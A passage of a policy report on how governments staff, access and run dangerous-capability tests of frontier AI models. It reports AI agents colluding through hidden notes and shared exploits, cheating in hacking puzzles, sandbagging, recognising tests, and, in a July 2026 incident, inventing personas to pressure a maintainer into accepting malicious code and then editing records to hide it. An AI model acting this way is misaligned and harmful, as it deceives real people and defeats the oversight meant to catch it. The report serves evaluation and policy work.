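But £145,000 is high by government standards. AISI advertised the non-technical post of strategy lead at £54,415. It reaches £145,000 by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the basic salaries of its researchers and engineers.

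Hiring rules were a difficulty as well as pay. AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, but British law normally requires the civil service to hold a fair and open competition for each post. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI was allowed to hire differently. The commission regulates civil service hiring, and the law lets it make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the commission piloted "Class Approvals". The commission set conditions for a type of job and for the interviews candidates had to pass, and AISI could hire a small number of people under those conditions. The commission expanded the pilot as AISI's reporting improved, and has since offered the method to other organisations.

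Open competition exists to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, so bypassing it risks favouritism. The Civil Service Commission monitors how AISI uses the approvals and publishes the senior appointments that departments make by exception. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* states that exceptions are time-limited. The time limit suits people who see government work as a "tour of duty", as some of them call it, but it also means that AISI has to keep replacing them.

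AISI could also offer work that was hard to find elsewhere. Its researchers get early access to models from several companies and don't have to turn their research into products. Well-known colleagues also helped attract recruits. CFG counted more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories among the early recruits, and Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board. Later leaders included people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They could judge a candidate's work and knew whom to ask.

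American federal pay goes higher than AISI's. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal scales at around $250,000, and criticises slow hiring and the lack of a statute authorising the American centre. Low pay therefore cannot be the main reason the centre stayed small. Its $10 million budget and uncertain future probably held it back more.

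The centre's future became more uncertain in 2025. Its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February, within weeks of the change of president, and it went through two more directors in 2026. The centre has perhaps a few dozen staff, and it will lose much of its experienced leadership if the White House takes three of its senior officials as planned. But it kept its budget from Congress, which was $10 million in both 2024 and 2026, and enough skilled staff to continue testing models. Without published staff numbers, it is hard to say how many of its original researchers remain.

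### How capacity fails

AISI has had turnover of its own. In June 2026 it was advertising for a director and a chief research officer, who were to lead it jointly. By the end of November it had two new directors, and its careers page listed Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist in June, as a former member of staff. Leung had also moved to vice-chair, so much of the top team had changed in half a year, while the government was abolishing the department AISI belonged to. The engineer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a new department needs 12 months to settle down, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported. Staff who leave AISI can leave their test software behind, but their contacts at the companies and their sense of when a result looks wrong are much harder to hand over.

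Borrowed staff are an even less secure basis for a testing body. The lending agency can call them back in a crisis, which is when the testing body needs them most. Contractors may also work for the developers whose models they test, and they take what they learn to their next client. The Institute for Progress proposes spending about a tenth of staff and overhead costs on contractors and grants. It regards staff loans as a stopgap that could not sustain even a small centre.

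Hiring from industry creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. He called the choice "expensive", and Anthropic's value has risen greatly since. Selling shares deals with past ties, but a researcher on a short posting may also be thinking about the next job. Barring staff from joining a tested company for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would also deter some of the people AISI most wants to hire.

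Gifts from companies are a similar problem. The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, which is different work from AISI's, but the government will still rely on the two companies' support for one institution while another looks for faults in their products. In the United States, the Institute for Progress supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could pay for some of the centre's activities. The foundation would bring in money quickly, but it would also let companies favour work that suits them unless the centre kept all such money away from its tests.

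Even a well-staffed institute may be unable to check a company's claims. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how developers build and train the leading models. If a company says it removed all material on dangerous viruses from a model's training data, AISI can ask the model about viruses. But if the answers are poor, AISI still cannot tell whether the company removed the material or trained the model to withhold it. More staff would help design better questions, but AISI would need the company's records to determine which explanation is correct.

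### Should a small country specialise?

A small country could build a miniature AISI or concentrate on one subject. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a "limited" American centre would cost $26 million a year. Many countries have lower wages, which would reduce the cost, but Canada's founding allocation was only about $7 million a year. A limited centre could run basic tests on new models but would have little capacity to work with companies and foreign partners, so it is a poor choice for a state that wants influence abroad.

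Singapore shows what a small state can do with a modest sum and an early start. It set up its Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and later gave it the job of a safety institute. One of the centre's subjects is content assurance, which means showing where AI-generated content came from and how it was made. Researchers can study this without secret intelligence or a company's unreleased models, so a small team can do original work that larger countries may want to use. Singapore also ran early adversarial tests, which gave its staff some practice in the kind of work AISI does.

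CFG's 2024 account of Singapore shows that the approach was feasible, but not that it led other governments to change their policies. Specialising also has a drawback, because a country that is expert only in tracing AI content has to rely on others to tell it that a new model can attack its power grid, and they may do so late or leave things out. Most small states would probably do best with one real speciality and a handful of generalists who can run other countries' tests and recognise a weak result. The generalists don't need to match AISI, but they do need to be permanent staff with security clearance, because an ally will not send a secret warning to a contractor.

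## Getting access to models before release

Even a large, experienced team can test only the models it can access. There are five ways to get access, and they differ in how early testers see a model and how much of it they see.

| Route | When it opens | What the tester gets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Release day | Answers with all safeguards on, and often only a summary of the model's reasoning | An account |
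| Downloaded weights | Release day | The whole model, which the tester can alter, retrain and run in private | The developer publishing the weights; enough computing power |
| Voluntary agreement | Usually some weeks before release | Whatever the two sides agree, often a version with weaker safeguards | The developer's continuing consent |
| Legal compulsion | When the law's conditions are met | Whatever the law allows and the request specifies | A market or jurisdiction that the developer cannot ignore |
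| Secure access to internal versions | While the developer is still building the model or using it in-house | Up to what the developer's own staff can see | A lot of trust, and secure premises |

Testers can use a company's public AI service even when the company refuses to cooperate, and they face the same defences a criminal would. But the company can record every question, which rules out tests that rely on secret information. If the model's weights can be downloaded, testers can avoid this problem by running the model on a government computer, but they get it no earlier than everyone else.

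Access to internal versions matters because a model can do harm before its release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays an account by OpenAI's security researchers, who traced the break-in at Hugging Face back to early May 2026. Agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and they later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A government that first sees a model in the month before its launch could easily miss such activity.

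### Why depth matters

Testers want a version of the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, and the release version to measure how well the safeguards hold. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network, a tester who has only the public version cannot easily tell whether it is unable to explain or has been trained to refuse. The difference matters because somebody may later find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them.

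The institutes also want to read the model's reasoning because, unlike the score alone, it may show that the model recognised a hacking test and deliberately underperformed.

Time is the other limit. Testers have to connect the model to their tools, run the tests, read the results and repeat any tests whose results look wrong. The developer then needs time to fix the problems they found. The Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the American scheme that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

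Deep access also carries risks. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safeguards against hacking turned off. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI is now building new network controls and live monitoring. After this incident, a developer could reasonably ask to see a testing body's containment measures before giving it a model without safeguards.

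### What developers want in return

Developers cooperate partly because they get expert help. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company cannot legally find out for itself. A private warning before launch is also much less damaging than a scandal after it. Under the 2024 American agreements, the US institute, working closely with its British counterpart, planned to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI later offered companies a single point of contact in a government where several agencies wanted to talk to them.

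AI companies also want protection for their secrets. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, warned clients that handing over a model early carries intellectual-property and competitive risks, and advised them to examine the terms before opting in. Information about a model's design, its training data and the results of its developer's own adversarial tests would be very valuable to a rival, and the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about all three.

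Goodwill is harder to measure, but it probably matters more than either. The government that asks for a model may also be a large customer, and it can impose export controls or propose new laws. A company may cooperate to stay on good terms with it. The US government can therefore get voluntary access more easily than a government with less to offer or threaten.

### Voluntary agreements from 2023 to 2026

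In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The Bletchley summit that November extended this to testing by governments. Neither promise specified which version of a model testers would see, or for how long. By 2024 British MPs were asking about reports that AISI could not get access to some of the models it expected.

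The first American agreements were more definite. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, but they quickly produced results. By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development.

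In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's new directives and the administration's AI plan. The agreements now support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through a taskforce that CAISI convenes. This allows deeper testing because the people who know most about weapons can work on the model directly.

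The renegotiation also shows that the original agreements gave little protection, since a change of government was enough to reopen them. The Congressional Research Service noted two further weaknesses in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Meta, for example, appears in neither the 2024 announcement nor the one from May 2026. Consent can also fail because of a third party, as AISI found in September 2026 when, according to Stan, the White House wanted American officials to review new models first.

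### The EU's power to evaluate a model

The European Union does not need a developer's consent to evaluate a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office can first demand documents and other information from the developer. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can then evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

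The AI Office has to consult a board of member states' representatives before it starts evaluating a model. The Commission's request for access has to give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards, which may let both sides avoid a formal demand.

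The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also request access to everything that the developer's own employees can reach. It can set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers asked. No published American agreement provides for nearly this much access.

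The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to check whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the developer, and review any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. These rules help limit conflicts of interest, but they also reduce the already small number of eligible experts, because many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have recently worked for a company that builds one.

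The EU's power is less useful for seeing a model early. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has to wait for the European launch. In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. But the Commission would first need to know enough about the model to suspect a breach.

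These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has evaluated a model under them since then, and Article 92 does not require it to announce requests for access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, May 2026) gives some reasons to expect a slow start: the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and qualified outside evaluators are scarce. It cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

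Christoph's best precedent, the EU's rules for very large online platforms, suggests that investigations will start early and penalties will come late. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The power to fine may still affect companies' behaviour even if it isn't used. The top fine under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Christoph calculates that 3% would cost Alphabet, Google's parent, more than €9 billion.

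### Executive Order 14409

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on consent, like the agreements with CAISI, but involves much more powerful agencies. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The version President Trump signed provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber-defence agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test and design the voluntary scheme. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. NIST has a say in designing the test, but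 the NSA director does not have to consult it about a particular model, so CAISI, the government's main testing body, has no guaranteed part in the decision.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model.

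Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause is clear, but it gives developers limited protection. It covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged, which would include export controls. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that felt coerced would have to sue under some other law.

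### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The order had classified the hacking test but not the framework, which many observers expected to read. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that officials went through the framework the next day with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

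Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to reporters anonymously. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open-weight models and applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version.

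Testing a near-final model shows what customers will get. Testers who see an earlier version may find a flaw that the developer was about to fix anyway, or miss an ability that appears with later training. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it and strong commercial reasons to play it down. A good scheme would probably test both early and near-final versions.

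Leaving out open-weight models is defensible, because a government can download them without permission and holding back American ones would mostly help their Chinese competitors. But the review then misses the one kind of model that nobody can withdraw after release. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

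The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several unknowns, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This is the most important question about the framework for an ally with its own testing body.

### Is it a licence in practice?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In remarks quoted by Nolan, he predicted that it would be far more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Lawyers have argued more mildly that the scheme may not stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray thinks that voluntary schemes tend to become standards that everyone has to meet once most of an industry has joined. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms'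 commentary, participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory" because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

The best evidence for this view is what the government did that summer. In June, Forlini reports, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. It then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. By then, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and Google may have been glad of the help, but they had also just seen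 the government restrict a competitor's models.

The administration can reply that its officials made a mandatory scheme voluntary, that the companies at the August meeting agreed to it, and that a developer who skips the review breaks no law. A real licensing requirement would make it illegal to release a model without permission. Some critics think the scheme is too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants rules that the government can enforce.

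"De facto licensing" is a fair description of June 2026, when the government blocked two models, although it used export controls rather than the order. It is less clear that the term fits the framework. The administration's case would be much stronger if a developer released a covered model without a review and suffered no retaliation, but section 3(c) would mean very little if the government responded to a refusal with export controls. Because of secrecy, outsiders may never learn that a model was covered, which makes the question harder to settle.

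### The NSA as author and judge

The other main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The administration's choice of the NSA is easy to understand, because it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, has staff cleared to handle secret methods, and can compare what a model can do with what hostile states already do.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to catch mistakes that the NSA might miss. These centres already have secure premises and do not depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because a company left off the list currently cannot tell why.

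The proposal would help more with technical mistakes than with independence, because the War Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with the centres that the Federation names. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, would go further. She sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under civilian leadership, in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

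Choosing the NSA also limits the scheme's reach abroad. Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign developer may have security concerns at home about giving its model to an American signals-intelligence agency. A French company, for example, might show a model to CAISI but would find it much harder to explain to the French government why it had given one to the NSA. The order may therefore strengthen American control over American models but make foreign companies less willing to take part.

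### What a 30-day review costs

Suppose a developer's nearest rival is about 90 days behind. If the model is otherwise ready and the launch waits for the full 30-day review, the developer loses a third of its lead.

However, a company usually has other work to do before a launch, such as running its own safety tests, making the model cheaper to run, and preparing customers. The review delays the launch only if it takes longer than the remaining work, and then only by the difference.

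| Other work left when a 30-day review starts | Delay | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 33% |
| 10 days | 20 days | 22% |
| 20 days | 10 days | 11% |
| 30 days or more | None | 0% |

Two reported features of the August framework push companies towards the top of this table. First, the review covers near-final models, which by definition have little work left. Second, the people briefed on the framework told Axios that employees would be "limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, although the wording is ambiguous. If she is right, the company would have to stop some of the remaining work and any research it was using the new model for. The trusted partners' head start could add to the delay. If they had the model for another 30 days and the company would not otherwise have staggered its launch, the total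 delay would be 60 days, or two thirds of the lead.

The delay matters less when an American rival's models go through the same review, because both companies lose the same time and the gap between them stays the same. Delays to successive models also do not add up if work on the next model continues during each review. A company loses ground mainly to competitors outside the scheme, especially Chinese developers of open-weight models. AISI estimated that recent Chinese models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. By that estimate, a full 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead.

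Governments can further reduce the burden of testing by starting earlier. Testers could spend a month on a version that the developer is still improving, then a few days checking whether the release version behaves differently. The developer would have to trust them with an unfinished model, but it would also hear about problems while there was still time to fix them.

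## Running a test of a dangerous ability

Once a testing body has obtained a model, it has to turn a vague worry, such as "this might help hackers", into a finding that somebody can act on. AISI, for example, measures a model's hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had completed one of its ranges for the first time. By December two newer models had completed the hardest range AISI had built.

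### From a threat to a task

Testers start by deciding who is attacking what, because whether a model is "dangerous" is too broad a question for an experiment to settle. They can test, for example, whether a model could take over a company's network for a criminal who had already got inside. Secret intelligence about real attackers can inform the choice of attacker and target, and the AI Security Institute pointed out this benefit of state-run evaluations in 2024.

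Testers then need tasks that stand in for the threat. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots and moved on to "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a model must find text hidden in a poorly secured system. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

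Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises the puzzles for neglecting the monitoring that a defended network would have. AISI therefore built its own cyber ranges and based their contents on its analysis of how AI could cause harm.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AI Security Institute staff estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Counting completed steps lets testers compare models that never finish. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The attacker starts with some access, so the range doesn't measure how hard it is to get in.

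### Setting the conditions

AISI tests the model with the developer's filters against hacking requests switched off. It gives the model software tools and a large computing budget, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The token budget strongly affects the result. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI and the private evaluator Irregular had already found that tests with small budgets underestimate what recent models can do. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measurement of the model's full ability.

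Running a finished range costs much less than designing one that still challenges the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one attempt with the full budget cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the cheapest open-weight model. Any testing body could afford ten attempts with Opus, which would cost about $850.

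The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in some ways, because no staff try to stop the model and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Scoring the attempts

Scoring a range is harder than its clear end point suggests, because a model can reach the end by breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all of which tried shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions in hacking puzzles.

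Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. If they count a cheat as a success, they may credit the model with a skill it doesn't have. Throwing out every such attempt can mislead too, because a real attacker has no rules to follow and finding a workaround takes some skill. It is probably best to report the results both with and without these attempts. A single attempt can run to millions of tokens, so AISI has released free software, including a program called Transect, that helps testers find the passages they need to check themselves.

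### Comparing models, and running out of test

The 20 hours for a human expert is an estimate, not a timed result, so the comparison with people is rough. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the models can be tested under the same conditions, but small differences still mean little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

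A test also stops being useful when every good model passes it. After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Its network follows many of the practices that defenders recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, the network has no planted way in.

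The two models in that title, both from OpenAI, succeeded in every attempt they finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a control, failed every time.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
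| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals are calculated from AISI's counts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The success rate on Zero Energy can hardly rise further, but the two models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest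 took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model succeeds in ten attempts out of ten. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of that result is *p* multiplied by itself ten times, or *p*¹⁰. The standard "exact" 95% interval excludes any rate so low that ten straight successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time. The lowest rate it allows is therefore the one for which

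*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

A model that succeeds in all ten attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost one in three. Testers would need about 35 successes in a row to raise the lower confidence limit on its success rate to 90%.

How much this matters depends on the decision, and for Zero Energy it hardly matters. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 74%, the bottom of its interval, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would spend about $230 per success, which is too close to $168 to change a defender's plans.

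If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed three successes against six about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range until the later version did. Based on these results, the AI Security Institute warned that a later version of the same model can change the institute's estimates, so a finding should always name the version tested.

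The interval also covers only chance variation within one range. All twelve attempts at Zero Energy target the same network, so AISI would need to run the test on several different networks to show how well the result carries over to others.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

If a model completes a range without cheating, it can do the task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had too small a budget, poor tools or bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly would still find it useful.

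Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial part, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

More recently, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in all 11 completed attempts. Both findings may be correct, because the targets and conditions differed and "hardened" has no agreed definition. But AISI's result shows that the September finding was not proof that well-secured networks were safe.

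Testers learn more from a model's failure when another model succeeds under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy help show that the range was not trivially easy, and the two newer models' success shows that it was solvable. Irregular's own network simulation had barely separated GPT-5.6 Sol, at 94%, from GPT-6 Astra, at 100%.

### When a model recognises the test

Test results are less reliable if models can tell when they are being tested. A model might deliberately do badly to appear harmless, which evaluators call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sandbagging and a lack of ability look the same in a score, which is another reason to distrust failures, though sandbagging cannot make a model appear to have an ability it lacks.

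Models can pick up a lot of clues about where they are running. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Testers can remove such clues, look in the transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test, and check whether its score rises sharply when they change the instructions. None of this is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging by having one team hide it in models and another team look for it. While detection is uncertain, a low score from a model that shows signs of recognising the test should count as very weak evidence that the model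 lacks the ability.

A model can also make the opposite mistake of treating real people as part of a simulation. After an incident in July, AISI had to ask whether this had happened in one of its own tests.

### Biology and safeguards

A tester can build a fake company for a model to hack, but cannot let it make a dangerous pathogen. Biological tests instead measure parts of the work, such as answering questions that experts find hard, planning experiments or using specialised software. In the 2024 joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with access to biological software sometimes did better than human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. That is worrying, but a model that can do one part of the work may still be little help with the rest, particularly the laboratory work. Biological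 findings therefore rely more on expert judgement than findings from a completed cyber range do.

When testing safeguards, evaluators leave the protections on and try to get past them. In the 2024 test, publicly available tricks worked in most cases. Developers often report the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and one trick that works reliably can defeat the safeguard, so the time a skilled team needs to find such a trick is often a better measure than the average refusal rate.

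### Writing a finding that a minister can use

A minister won't know what "12 of 12 on Zero Energy" means, so AISI could explain that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can take over a well-secured company network that no one is actively defending, without human help and typically for less than $200. A model released in July could not do this.

The minister also needs to know the limits of the result. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Defenders could make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52% of Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result also does not mean that an ordinary OpenAI customer can do this, because the public version has safeguards.

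Test results are also easier to interpret against a reference point, such as OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability. A model meets it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Although the range simulates only one network, its results are reasonable evidence for the part of the definition about attacking hardened targets. They are much weaker evidence for the alternative criterion, finding unknown flaws in many real critical systems.

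Finally, a minister will ask how long there is to prepare. AISI estimated in the summer that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. If that still holds, anyone could download a model with hacking abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's between about March and June 2027, and perhaps sooner because GPT-6 Astra already had the ability. That is an extrapolation, but it gives a department a date to work towards. The NCSC issued its own warning to organisations alongside the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

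### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten of the attempts, agents used that access against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

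Nine of the 43 attempts with Mythos 5 involved such actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the attempts were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts. This also undermines the test itself, because intervals like those in the table are valid only if one attempt cannot help another.

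AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the attempts within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation live, so the team learned of it from general security monitoring.

Several of the causes were AISI's own mistakes. In some attempts, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, but the risk to the maintainer was the same even if they thought he or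 she was fictional.

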